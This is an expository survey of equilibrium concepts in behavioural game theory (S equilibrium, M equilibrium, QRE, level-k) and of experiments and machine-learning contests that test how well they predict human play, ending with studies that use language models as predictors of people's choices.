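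The closest outside evidence is an experiment by Friedman and Ward, who tested some of the theory's assumptions but not the sets it predicts. Their results broadly support monotonicity, with some exceptions among row players, and contradict unbiased beliefs, as M equilibrium would lead us to expect. Friedman and Ward did not test whether wrong beliefs still rank the options correctly, the assumption that distinguishes M equilibrium from a theory that allows any errors in beliefs.

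## S equilibrium and its test on thirteen games

Two years after M equilibrium appeared in print, Goeree, one of its two inventors, and García-Pola argued that its sets are too large in some games and too small in others. They proposed S equilibrium, which requires players to identify only their best option and uses one parameter to limit how often they choose anything else.

### The case against M equilibrium

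Suppose two players each choose between an option that always pays 10 dollars and one that always pays nothing. Almost everyone would take the money. M equilibrium predicts only that each player takes it more than half the time, so its prediction would hold even if 45 per cent of people turned the money down. Its choice sets contain every regular QRE, including those in which play is nearly random.

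Goeree and García-Pola's game g3 creates the opposite problem. These are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| **B** | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| **Y** | 20 | 40 | 100 |

Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities with which the other player chooses R, B and Y. R pays more than B if *y* > *b*, B pays more than Y if *r* > *y*, and R pays more than Y if *r* > *b*. Suppose players choose Y most often, then B, then R. R then pays more than B because *y* > *b*, so M equilibrium requires players to choose R more often than B, and this ranking fails. The other five strict rankings fail in similar ways. The only M equilibrium is a single point, at which players choose each option a third of the time and expect others to do the same. This point is also the only regular QRE.

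In the experiment, players chose R 14 per cent of the time, B 38 and Y 48. Against this mix, Y earned 66 points, R 61 and B 59. The most common choice was the best one, and players' only mistake was choosing B more often than R. Choosing B instead of R cost 2 points, or about one Australian cent, and the game counted for payment only half the time. Goeree and García-Pola think it is unrealistic to expect players to rank the options they should avoid.

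A researcher could answer the objection about size and keep M equilibrium by requiring players to choose each worse option less than a fixed fraction as often as the next better one. This would not help in g3, where the problem is that M equilibrium ranks the inferior options at all.

### What S equilibrium requires

An S equilibrium is also a pair of sets, one of choices and one of beliefs. As before, σⱼ is the probability with which a player chooses option *j*, and πⱼ(σ) and πⱼ(ω) are its expected payoffs given the others' actual play and given the player's beliefs. For a chosen number ε between 0 and 1, and for every player and option:

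1. πⱼ(ω) is below the highest payoff under the player's beliefs if and only if πⱼ(σ) is below the highest payoff under actual play.
2. If πⱼ(σ) is below the highest payoff, then σⱼ < ε × the probability of the player's most common choice.

Beliefs may therefore be wrong about everything except which option is best. Players must choose that option most often, but they can choose the inferior ones with any relative frequency. In g3, three of the six rankings satisfy these conditions when ε is close to 1: Y, B, R; R, Y, B; and B, R, Y. Each covers a sixth of the triangle of mixed strategies, or a twelfth when ε = 1/2.

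The parameter ε limits how large any one choice set can be. With three options and a single best one, a set covers at most 2ε²/[(1 + ε)(1 + 2ε)] of the triangle:

| ε | Players choose the best option more than | Largest possible set, share of triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 75% | 3.6% |
| 1/3 | 60% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 16.7% |
| 2/3 | 43% | 22.9% |
| close to 1 | 33% | 33.3% |

An M choice set covers at most 16.7 per cent of this triangle. S equilibrium is therefore more precise than M equilibrium only if ε is fairly small, and it can be less precise if ε is above 1/2.

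If two options tie for the highest payoff, players may divide their choices between them in any way. The resulting sets are usually lines or points. In each game, Goeree and García-Pola keep only the sets with the most dimensions, which they call robust, because they consider the others irrelevant to real behaviour.

Every Nash equilibrium meets the two conditions for every ε, because its players never choose an inferior option and have correct beliefs. Every finite game therefore has an S equilibrium. M choice sets follow Myerson's idea that worse mistakes are rarer than milder ones, whereas S choice sets follow Selten's weaker idea that any mistake is rarer than the best choice. Goeree and García-Pola prove that a profile belongs to an S choice set for some ε exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which players must give each option some minimum probability. These profiles include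 every regular QRE.

### The chain-store game

In the chain-store game, let *p* be the probability that the incumbent fights and *q* the probability that the entrant stays out. As before, entry is better if *p* is below 1/3, and acquiescing is better whenever there is any chance of entry. The incumbent must therefore fight less than ε times as often as it acquiesces, so *p* is below ε/(1 + ε).

With ε = 1/3, *p* is below 1/4, so entry is always better. The entrant must then stay out less than a third as often as it enters, so *q* is also below 1/4. With ε = 2/3, *p* can be as high as 2/5, which is enough to make staying out the better choice. A second set appears:

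| ε | Entrant's better choice | Incumbent fights (*p*) | Entrant stays out (*q*) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Enter | below 1/4 | below 1/4 | 6.3% |
| 2/3 | Enter | below 1/3 | below 2/5 | 13.3% |
| 2/3 | Stay out | 1/3 to 2/5 | above 3/5 | 2.7% |

The belief sets depend only on the entrant, because acquiescing is the incumbent's best choice unless it is certain that the entrant will stay out. The entrant must expect a fight with probability below 1/3 in the sets where it usually enters, and above 1/3 in the set where it usually stays out.

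When ε is below 1/2, the only set with any area surrounds the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the entrant enters and the incumbent acquiesces. S equilibrium then agrees with subgame perfection while allowing mistakes of a realistic size. The equilibrium in which the incumbent is certain to fight also meets the two conditions, because the incumbent is indifferent if the entrant never enters. However, it lies on a line without area, so it fails the robustness requirement. As ε approaches 1, the two sets grow into the M choice sets, which cover 25 per cent in total.

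### The experiment

Goeree and García-Pola recruited 141 people for 16 sessions of eight or nine people. Six sessions took place in a laboratory and ten online. They used three games for three players (G1 to G3) and ten games for two players (g1 to g10), all symmetric with three options for each player. Players faced changing opponents for 15 rounds, or for seven in g4, g5 and g6. As in Goeree and Louis's experiment, players stated their beliefs in every round, saw the opponent's choice afterwards, and were paid for either the game or the belief question, picked at random. They earned about 27 Australian dollars on average, including a show-up fee and payment for unrelated tasks.

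The researchers compared the theories with Selten's measure of predictive success, which subtracts the area of a prediction from its hit rate. The reported hit rates imply that each observation is one person's choice frequencies over all rounds of a game. To be fair to the idea that a modeller can adjust QRE and level-k after seeing the data, the researchers counted everything that either model could predict: all regular QRE, and level-k with any mix of levels. For S equilibrium they chose the ε with the highest score. With one ε for all thirteen games, that was 0.167, or about 1/6:

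| All games together | Hit rate | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S equilibrium | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Regular QRE | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Level-k | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

S equilibrium was right about as often as regular QRE with a prediction a quarter of the size. These are the scores for single games, with ε fitted to each:

| Game | ε | S equilibrium | Regular QRE | Level-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
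| G1 | 0.167 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| G2 | 0.364 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| G3 | 0.750 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| g1 | 0.875 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| g2 | 0.154 | 0.70 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| g3 | 0.071 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| g4 | 0.167 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| g5 | 0.750 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| g6 | 0.167 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| g7 | 0.154 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| g8 | 0.154 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| g9 | 0.250 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
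| g10 | 0.154 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

Level-k beats S equilibrium in G2, G3 and g1, and regular QRE beats it in G3. S equilibrium leads regular QRE by 0.04 or less in five other games. More than two thirds of its total lead over regular QRE comes from g2, g7 and g10, so the result depends a good deal on which games the researchers included.

### Mistakes that do not vanish

Goeree and García-Pola designed several of the games to challenge refinements of Nash equilibrium. In g1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose R, and it is both trembling-hand perfect and proper:

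| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 10 | 120 | 10 |
| **B** | 10 | 100 | 240 |
| **Y** | 10 | 110 | 120 |

Only 7 per cent of choices were R, while 71 per cent were B and 22 per cent Y. If everyone chose B, R would be the best reply, since it pays 120 against B. But B pays 230 more than R against Y, so B is the best choice as long as opponents choose Y at least 9 per cent as often as B. Refinements select R because they assume that deviations such as Y become vanishingly rare. With the actual frequencies, B earned 124 points on average, Y 105 and R 88. Logit QRE fits these averages almost perfectly too, so g1 is evidence against the refinements but does not favour S equilibrium over models with errors.

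The next three games show that no refinement predicts consistently which equilibrium people reach:

- In g4, everyone choosing R is a perfect equilibrium and everyone choosing B is a proper one. R is the best choice only if players think the more costly mistake, Y, is likelier than the less costly mistake, B. Ninety-one per cent of choices were B.
- In g5, R is again perfect and B proper, but 77 per cent of choices were R and 20 per cent B.
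- In g6, there are three symmetric equilibria, and all are proper. In one, everyone chooses Y, and in the other two, players mostly choose B. Ninety-one per cent of choices were Y.

Goeree and García-Pola's explanation is that people choose options that are best for a large set of beliefs. This is plausible, because players who are unsure what others will do are more likely to hold a belief from a large set than from a small one. But the definition of S equilibrium does not involve the size of belief sets, so the explanation adds a hypothesis to the theory. Regular QRE scores nearly as well in g5 and g6.

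### Identical options and unreachable choices

In g7, R and B are identical, so every QRE predicts that players choose them equally often, and less often than Y. Players chose R 65 per cent of the time, B 29 per cent and Y 6 per cent, and no player's choices fit regular QRE. S equilibrium allows any division between options that tie for best, and it captured half the players. In g8, R and Y are almost identical, but R is never better than Y and sometimes worse. Logit QRE predicts nearly equal frequencies for them, but players chose R 18 per cent of the time and Y 76 per cent. Other regular QRE can produce a gap this large, and regular QRE scores 0.71 in g8, against 0.72 for S equilibrium.

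Regular QRE has more trouble with g2:

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| **B** | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| **Y** | 80 | 100 | 40 |

B's payoff exceeds Y's by 20(*r* − *y*), so B is better than Y only if opponents choose R more often than Y. But when B is the most common choice, Y pays more than R, so monotonicity requires players to choose Y more often than R, which makes Y better than B. B therefore cannot be the most common choice in any regular QRE or M equilibrium, yet players chose it 88 per cent of the time. S equilibrium puts no direct condition on how often players choose Y relative to R, so it allows B to be the most common choice as long as Y does not pay more than B. Trembling-hand perfection allows it too, because B is a best reply when everyone else means to choose B and mistakes towards R are at least as common as mistakes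 towards Y.

Level-k makes the same prediction for g9 and g10. In both games, R is the best reply to random play and to itself, so every level above 0 should choose it. In g9, 58 per cent of choices were R. In g10, where R is the best reply to a much smaller set of beliefs, only 8 per cent were R and 89 per cent were B.

### What players expected

The belief data count against the assumptions of both QRE and level-k. Over all thirteen games, 63.8 per cent of choices were best replies to the player's stated beliefs, 25.6 per cent were second-best replies and 10.6 per cent were the worst. Average beliefs differed significantly from average choices in every game, which contradicts QRE. In each game, players underestimated how often the most common choice was made. In g4, for instance, they expected B 56 per cent of the time, but it was chosen 91 per cent of the time. Only 3.7 per cent of beliefs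 matched a level-k belief. That test is severe, though, because a level-k belief must either give every option an equal chance or be certain of one. Someone 90 per cent sure that the opponent would choose R would presumably not count as a match.

In G2, 37 per cent of choices were best replies to stated beliefs and 43 per cent were the worst possible replies. This does not fit Goeree and García-Pola's claim that subjects chose better replies more often in all thirteen games. S equilibrium's assumption about how people respond to beliefs therefore fails in G2, which is also one of the games where S equilibrium does worse than level-k.

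Consequential unbiasedness, the assumption that beliefs pick out the option that is really best, held for 78.2 per cent of stated beliefs. Goeree and García-Pola do not compare this figure with chance, and in some games chance alone would give a high rate. We can work this out for the three games whose payoffs appear above, by asking what share of the triangle of possible beliefs makes the right option best:

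| Game | Best option given actual play | Share of all possible beliefs | Share of stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | B | 92% | 98.3% |
| g2 | B (tied with Y) | 50% for B alone | 100% |
| g3 | Y | 33% | 58.8% |

The 58.8 per cent rate in g3, the lowest in the thirteen games, is better evidence for the theory than the 98.3 per cent rate in g1, which is barely above what random beliefs would produce.

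The 100 per cent in g2 is misleading. Since 88 per cent of choices were B but only 54 per cent were best replies, at least a third of all choices were B even though the player's own belief made Y better. Those beliefs can count as unbiased only because R and Y were equally common to the nearest percentage point, so B and Y were virtually tied. The thirteen rates, weighted by the number of choices, average about 84 per cent, not 78.2. A rate of about 52 per cent for g2 would account for the difference. If only about 52 per cent of beliefs in g2 favoured B, that is no more than chance, and the theory does not explain why nearly everyone chose B.

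### How much depends on the parameter

S equilibrium's weakest point is ε. Goeree and García-Pola interpret it as a game's complexity, meaning how hard it is to find the best reply, but they give no way to calculate it from the payoff table. They estimate it after the experiment by two methods that often disagree. Selten's measure gives 0.07 for g3 where a likelihood method gives 1.00, 0.875 against 0.31 for g1, and 0.75 against 0.26 for g5. If ε were a stable property of each game, the two methods should give similar values.

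The likelihood method also favors the theory. It gives a perfect fit whenever the average choices in a session fall inside the predicted set, however large that set is, so a higher ε can never make the fit worse. In g1, for example, the estimate of 0.31 is the frequency of Y divided by that of B. By this test, the data do not reject S equilibrium in any game, while they reject logit QRE in nine and level-k in seven. The result shows that the most common choice was also the best one in nearly every session. The exception is one session of g3, whose average lies outside the predicted set even with ε at its maximum. Goeree and García-Pola point out that every choice by an opponent in g3 has two best replies, which makes it hard for a group to settle.

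To address the charge of overfitting, they estimated each model on some of the games and used the result to predict the others, for many combinations of games. S equilibrium fitted better than each rival in at least 99.7 per cent of comparisons. This shows that one value of ε can fit several games, but the test again compares a region with single points and does not penalize the region's size. A version of the theory that predicts a single point gives better evidence. It assigns the best option the probability 1/(1 + 2ε) and each of the others ε/(1 + 2ε). On new games, it beat logit QRE in 97 per cent of comparisons, level-k in 98 per cent, and μ equilibrium, the one-parameter version of M equilibrium, in 74 per cent.

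Goeree and García-Pola argue that their rivals' practice is worse. A researcher using QRE can choose among several forms of the response function, and can fit one precision for everyone, one for each game or one for each person. The version that fits best then looks like an exact prediction, although it was chosen from a set of models whose size nobody has counted. Registering the model in advance only partly solves this. With 120 choices in g1, a standard test would accept logit QRE for any average within a band around its curve, so even a registered point prediction implicitly covers an area.

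This argument is sound, and it applies to S equilibrium as well. If ε can change from game to game, S equilibrium can fit any outcome it allows at some ε, but Goeree and García-Pola subtract only the area at the ε they picked. Using one ε for all the games largely meets this objection, and S equilibrium still leads by 0.52 to 0.38. But the value they use, 1/6, comes from the same data. A similar limit on mistakes in regular QRE would have reduced its area too, and they did not impose one.

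It is also doubtful that ε = 1/6 would suit other kinds of games. In Ochs's matching pennies, column players should usually choose Right, and row players should choose Up if the probability of Left is above 20 per cent. With ε = 1/6, column players can choose Left at most one time in seven, so Up cannot be better. Only the Nash equilibrium remains, and it matches none of Ochs's four blocks of data. Regular QRE captures the first three blocks, but S equilibrium does so only if ε is above 0.9. In every variant that Friedman and Ward used, row players split fairly evenly between their two options, which again requires a high ε.

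No other group appears to have tested S equilibrium. In May 2026 the economics database IDEAS listed Goeree and García-Pola's paper only as a 2023 working paper. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) repeats their criticism that M equilibrium's sets can be too permissive, but uses it to motivate further theory and does not test it. Friedman and Ward found that people more often choose whichever of two options is better given their beliefs. This supports S equilibrium as much as M equilibrium, because the two theories differ over inferior options only when players have at least three options.

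## Predicting play across many games at once

S equilibrium's lead over its rivals depended a good deal on which thirteen games Goeree and García-Pola chose. Any comparison based on a few games has this problem, because the theory that predicts best can differ from game to game. Some researchers have therefore collected data on play in dozens or thousands of games and tested which theory predicts best on average.

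Researchers also need to guard against theories that fit well only because someone has adjusted them to the data. In held-out testing, they fit each theory's parameters to one part of the data, the training data, and score its predictions on the rest, the test data. A model with many parameters can match chance patterns in the training data that do not recur in the test data.

### Forty games drawn at random

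Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, studied 40 two-player games with randomly drawn payoffs, selected so that each game's only equilibrium was mixed. The payoffs were chances of winning 4 cents, and the two players' chances always added up to 100 per cent. Each pair of subjects played one game for 500 rounds. Thirty games, played by one pair each, supplied the training data, and the other ten, played by nine pairs each, supplied the test data.

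This is one of the ten test games. The table gives the first player's chance of winning:

| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | 77% | 35% |
| **First player: B** | 8% | 48% |

In equilibrium, first players choose A 49 per cent of the time and second players 16 per cent. In the last 100 rounds, first players averaged 63 per cent and second players 31 per cent. Given that behaviour, first players won 48 per cent of the time with A and 36 per cent with B.

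O'Neill and his critics had argued about whether a prediction that is off by this much counts as close. Erev and colleagues proposed a way to settle it. To predict how often a new pair will choose A, we can use a theory, or we can watch *m* other pairs play the same game and average how often they choose A. The theory's equivalent number of observations is the *m* at which the two predictions are equally accurate.

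Let *S*² be the variance among people who play the same role in the same game. Even someone who knew the true average would miss a new player by a squared error of *S*² on average. Estimating that average from *m* pairs adds a further *S*²/*m*. If a theory's mean squared error is *M*, its own inaccuracy adds *M* − *S*². The two methods are equally good when *S*²/*m* = *M* − *S*², so

equivalent number of observations = *S*² / (*M* − *S*²).

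In the last 100 rounds of the test games, *S*² was 0.0384 and equilibrium had an *M* of 0.0666. The difference is 0.0282, which corresponds to a typical miss of 17 percentage points, and the equivalent number is 0.0384/0.0282, or 1.36. For reinforcement learning, *M* was 0.0414, the typical miss was under 6 points and the equivalent number was about 12.7. These are the results for some of the theories:

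| Theory | All 500 rounds | First 100 | Last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Impulse balance, with double weight on losses | 5.3 | 3.4 | 28.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
| Fictitious play with errors | 8.9 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| The same, with errors scaled to how much payoffs vary | 13.6 | 7.1 | 107.1 |

Watching a single pair therefore predicted play in the first 100 rounds better than equilibrium did. After 400 rounds of practice, equilibrium predicted play better than watching one pair did, but worse than watching two.

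The gap between equilibrium and the other theories is large and consistent, but the ranking of the other theories is fragile. A difference of only 0.002 in *M* separates a score of 16.3 from one of 107.1, because the formula divides by a number close to zero when a theory is nearly as accurate as possible. The score also rises when people differ more from each other, since each observed pair is then less informative.

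The experiment also shows why models should be tested on games they were not fitted to. A five-parameter model that combines reinforcement learning with fictitious play fitted the 30 training games best, with an error of 0.0211 against 0.0223 for reinforcement learning alone. On the ten test games it predicted worse than reinforcement learning, with an error of 0.0284 against 0.0274.

### Ten data sets of games played once

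Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten published experiments, including those of Goeree and Holt and of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker. The combined data contain 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They divided the games into ten parts and predicted play in each part with models fitted to the other nine. They repeated this with ten random divisions. Holding out whole games is a stricter test than holding out some of the choices in each game, because the models are never fitted to choices from the games they must predict.

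The score is the likelihood, the probability that a model gave to the choices people actually made. Nash equilibrium fails this test because, in 82 per cent of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to something that at least one subject did. One such choice makes the likelihood of the whole data set zero, however well equilibrium predicts the other choices.

Wright and Leyton-Brown repaired the theory by assuming that each player follows the equilibrium with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an option at random. If ε were 60 per cent and the equilibrium choice were one option out of three, the model would predict that players choose that option 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent. They fitted ε to the training data. Many games have several equilibria, so they reported the score of the best one, the worst one and the average. The best score is an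 upper limit, not a real forecast, because they picked that equilibrium by looking at the test data.

Even with this help, the repaired theory had a lower average score than every behavioural model in all but two of the data sets. The fitted ε was well over one half, so most of the prediction was random noise.

The five behavioural models rest on two ideas. In quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and noisy introspection, people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In level-k and the cognitive hierarchy, people reason only a few steps ahead. Quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, combines the two. On the pooled data the ranking was:

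1. Quantal level-k.
2. Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy, which were about equal.
3. QRE and noisy introspection.
4. Nash equilibrium with random errors.

In several of the separate data sets, the second and third groups swapped places, which suggests that limited reasoning and costly errors are distinct features of behaviour and that a good model needs both.

Quantal level-k has five parameters, and Wright and Leyton-Brown tested 29 variants to see which parameters were necessary. They recommend a variant with two, a cognitive hierarchy in which players at every level make logit errors and know that lower levels do too. Typical estimates were an average of τ = 1.12 steps of reasoning and a precision of λ = 0.20 with payoffs in cents. With these values, a third of players choose at random, and a player who expects one option to pay 5 cents more than the other chooses it with odds of e^(0.20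 × 5), or 2.7 to 1.

Under the recommended model, the test data were 10^110 times as likely as under random choice, compared with 10^109 for quantal level-k and about 10^90 for the cognitive hierarchy without logit errors. The factors are so large because a small advantage on each choice multiplies over many choices. The lead over quantal level-k is less secure than the lead over the plain cognitive hierarchy, since Wright and Leyton-Brown selected the recommended model by its score on these same games. How well a model fit the training data was a poor guide to how well it predicted the test data. Models had the same rank on both only 45 per cent of the time, and one variant fell from fifth to fourteenth.

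### How much of the predictable variation a theory captures

A likelihood of 10^110 does not tell us how much better a model could do. People who face the same game choose differently, so no theory based only on the payoff table can predict every choice. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a model with both a naive guess and the best prediction possible from the same information:

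completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

The researchers use a lookup table to estimate the lowest achievable error. For each game, the table records the most common choice in the training data and predicts that choice for everyone in the test data. This requires many observations of every game, so for this estimate they hold out some choices from each game rather than whole games.

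They applied the measure to first-time play in three-by-three games, drawing on 23,137 choices in 486 games. The error is the share of choices that a model predicts wrongly. A random guess is wrong about two thirds of the time. These are the results for the cognitive hierarchy model in three overlapping groups of games:

| Games | Model's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
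| No option is dominated by another | 49% | 41% | 68% |
| The players' highest joint payoff requires a choice that no level-k player makes | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| One option is much the best against random play | 28% | 27% | 97% |

The model makes fewer mistakes in the second group than in the first, but it is no more complete, because play in the second group is easier to predict. The 97 per cent is not surprising, since the researchers selected those games by the feature the model relies on. In every game, the fitted model predicted the level-1 choice, which is the best response to an opponent who picks at random. This rule therefore achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing even where it has no special advantage.

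The error rate that Fudenberg and colleagues use does not account for how common a choice is. If one model predicts that 51 per cent of people will choose an option and another predicts 95 per cent, both get the same score.

Algorithms can help find patterns in play that existing models miss. Fudenberg and Liang (2020), in *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, report that the cognitive hierarchy model was 76 per cent complete on 86 games from six earlier papers. They also trained decision trees, which predict play by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about a game's features. The trees correctly predicted the most common choice in 14 games where the level-1 rule did not. In each of these games, people preferred an option that paid almost as much on average as the level-1 choice but had less variable payoffs.

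Suppose one option pays 90, 15 or 15, depending on the opponent's choice, and another always pays 38. The first has the higher average, 40, so it is the level-1 choice. If people value a payoff by its square root, the first option is worth 5.7 on average and the second 6.2, so they choose the second. Fudenberg and Liang added one parameter, α, to the level-1 rule, replacing each payoff *u* with *u*^α. The new rule predicted at least as well as the trees.

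To check whether the rule fit well only because it was flexible, they generated 2,000 random patterns of play and measured how closely the rule could match them. The resulting measure, which they call restrictiveness, is 0 for a theory that can match any pattern and 1 for a theory that does no better than the naive guess. The level-1 rule with α scored 0.91, so its success with real people does not come from being able to fit any pattern. Subtracting the area from the hit rate serves the same purpose for theories that predict sets.

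Fudenberg and Liang also used an algorithm to find games in which this rule should fail. When new subjects played those games, the rule did predict poorly. A model's completeness on one collection of games therefore may not hold on another.

### A neural network and 2,416 games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They generated 1,208 two-by-two payoff tables, or 2,416 games counting each role separately, and 4,673 people made 93,460 choices. Each person played 20 games against changing opponents without feedback and could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents from one game picked at random.

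The researchers trained a neural network, a flexible statistical model that learned to turn the eight numbers in a payoff table into a predicted choice frequency. It contains no assumptions about reasoning or equilibrium. They then scored each theory by how much of the network's improvement over random guessing it achieved, using games held out from the fitting:

| Model | Completeness relative to the network |
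|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 with logit errors and risk aversion | 82% |
| Two steps of reasoning, with noise that depends on the game | 96% |
| Steps of reasoning and noise that both depend on the game | 97% |

These percentages are not comparable with those of Fudenberg and colleagues. The network predicts play in games that were not in its training data, so a better network might exist, whereas a lookup table is built from other people's play in the same games.

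The last two rows show what the simpler models miss. Zhu and colleagues kept the structure of a behavioural model but let a network set some of its parameters separately for each game. When they fixed the depth of reasoning at two steps and let only the noise vary, the model almost matched the unrestricted network, and letting the depth vary too added one point. How reliably people best respond seems to change from game to game much more than how many steps ahead they reason. Players' own noise also mattered more than their beliefs about the opponent's noise.

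Critics of QRE have pointed out that researchers can fit many different results if they choose the amount of noise for each game after seeing the data. Here the network had to predict the noise in new games from their payoffs, so the differences in noise between games must be systematic.

Zhu and colleagues summarised these differences in an index of complexity calculated from a game's payoff table. The index depends on, among other things, how many rounds of reasoning the equilibrium requires, how hard the options are to compare, and how much the payoffs vary. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 people, choices responded less to differences in expected payoff when the index was high. People also took longer and were less sure of their choices in those games, though the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24.

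In S equilibrium, Goeree and García-Pola interpret the parameter ε as a game's complexity, but they have to estimate it from the choices it is meant to explain. A researcher might be able to use the index to predict at least some of the variation in ε before observing those choices.

The collection is also limited to two-by-two games with at least one equilibrium in definite choices, so it excludes matching pennies and games like those of Ochs or of Erev and colleagues.

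### Language models as predictors

Other researchers have used language models to predict what people will do. For their 1,500 variants of the 11–20 game, Manning and Horton wrote instructions describing different depths of strategic reasoning, then used the mixture of instructions that best reproduced Arad and Rubinstein's original results. Instructions with no basis in theory, such as telling the model to pose as a historical figure, sometimes reproduced people's choices in one version of the game but failed in others.

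Manning and Horton fixed the mixture before designing the 883,320 games from which they drew the 1,500 at random. In a preregistered experiment, 4,500 people each played one game. On average, the instructed model gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that the same model gave them without instructions, 1.48 times the probability that the cognitive hierarchy gave them, and 1.38 times the probability that Nash equilibrium gave them. Equilibrium seems to have predicted slightly better than the cognitive hierarchy here, perhaps because many of the games had an option that was best whatever the opponent did. Because Manning and Horton drew the games at random, they can extend these averages to all 883,320 games, but not to games outside this family.

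*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of language models. In each pair, one model had learned only to continue text, and the other had been trained further to give answers that people approve of. For the games that Zhu and colleagues had collected, the further-trained model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 57 of the 71 usable pairs. Its predictions were also closer to Nash equilibrium. In ten-round games with the same partner, including the prisoner's dilemma, the models without further training did better in 81 comparisons and worse in 13. Shapira and colleagues think the extra training pushes predictions towards how people are supposed to behave, which helps in simple one-shot games and hurts when people retaliate or return favours.

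They also report that equilibrium predictions have a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices in the one-shot games. Completeness is only 22 per cent in the same data, but the two scores measure different things. If equilibrium predicts that 100 per cent of people will choose an option in one game and 0 per cent in another, and 75 and 25 per cent actually do, the correlation is perfect but each prediction is wrong by 25 points. Nash equilibrium often predicts the more popular option correctly but greatly exaggerates its popularity. The two studies may also have used different equilibria in games that have more than one. Shapira and colleagues used the mixed equilibrium.

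Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, gave a language model scores from 1 to 5 for traits such as altruism and trust, and asked it to play ten roles in classic games. They compared its choices with 119,147 decisions by people in more than 35 countries. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to match human behaviour closely. Scores fitted to a person's choices in some games also predicted that person's choices in a game not used in the fitting. Jackson and colleagues warn that these results do not establish that the model has captured people's motives or reasoning, because nobody can see how it turns the scores into choices.

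### Beliefs, and the theories left out

None of these contests includes M equilibrium or S equilibrium. One obstacle is that a set of outcomes does not give each choice a probability, so neither likelihood nor squared error can score it. The versions that predict particular frequencies, such as μ equilibrium, could be included unchanged.

The data of Zhu and colleagues would also allow a direct test of the sets, since each payoff table comes with about 39 choices per role. A researcher could measure how often the two roles' observed choice frequencies fall inside a theory's sets, then subtract the area those sets cover. Many cases near a boundary would be uncertain, because a frequency based on 39 choices has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. In two-option games, M equilibrium allows the same choices as S equilibrium with ε close to 1, so the test could show whether a smaller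 ε improves the prediction. It could not separate M equilibrium from regular QRE, which allows nearly the same choices.

Comparing models only on how well they predict choices shows which one predicts best on average, but different ways of thinking can lead to the same choices. The level-1 rule predicts well in all the collections of one-shot games, but a player might follow it because they expect the opponent to choose at random, or because they add up the payoffs in each row without considering the opponent. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment, one of the ten that Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled, also recorded players' beliefs, which were often inconsistent with their choices, but the pooled analysis used only the choices.
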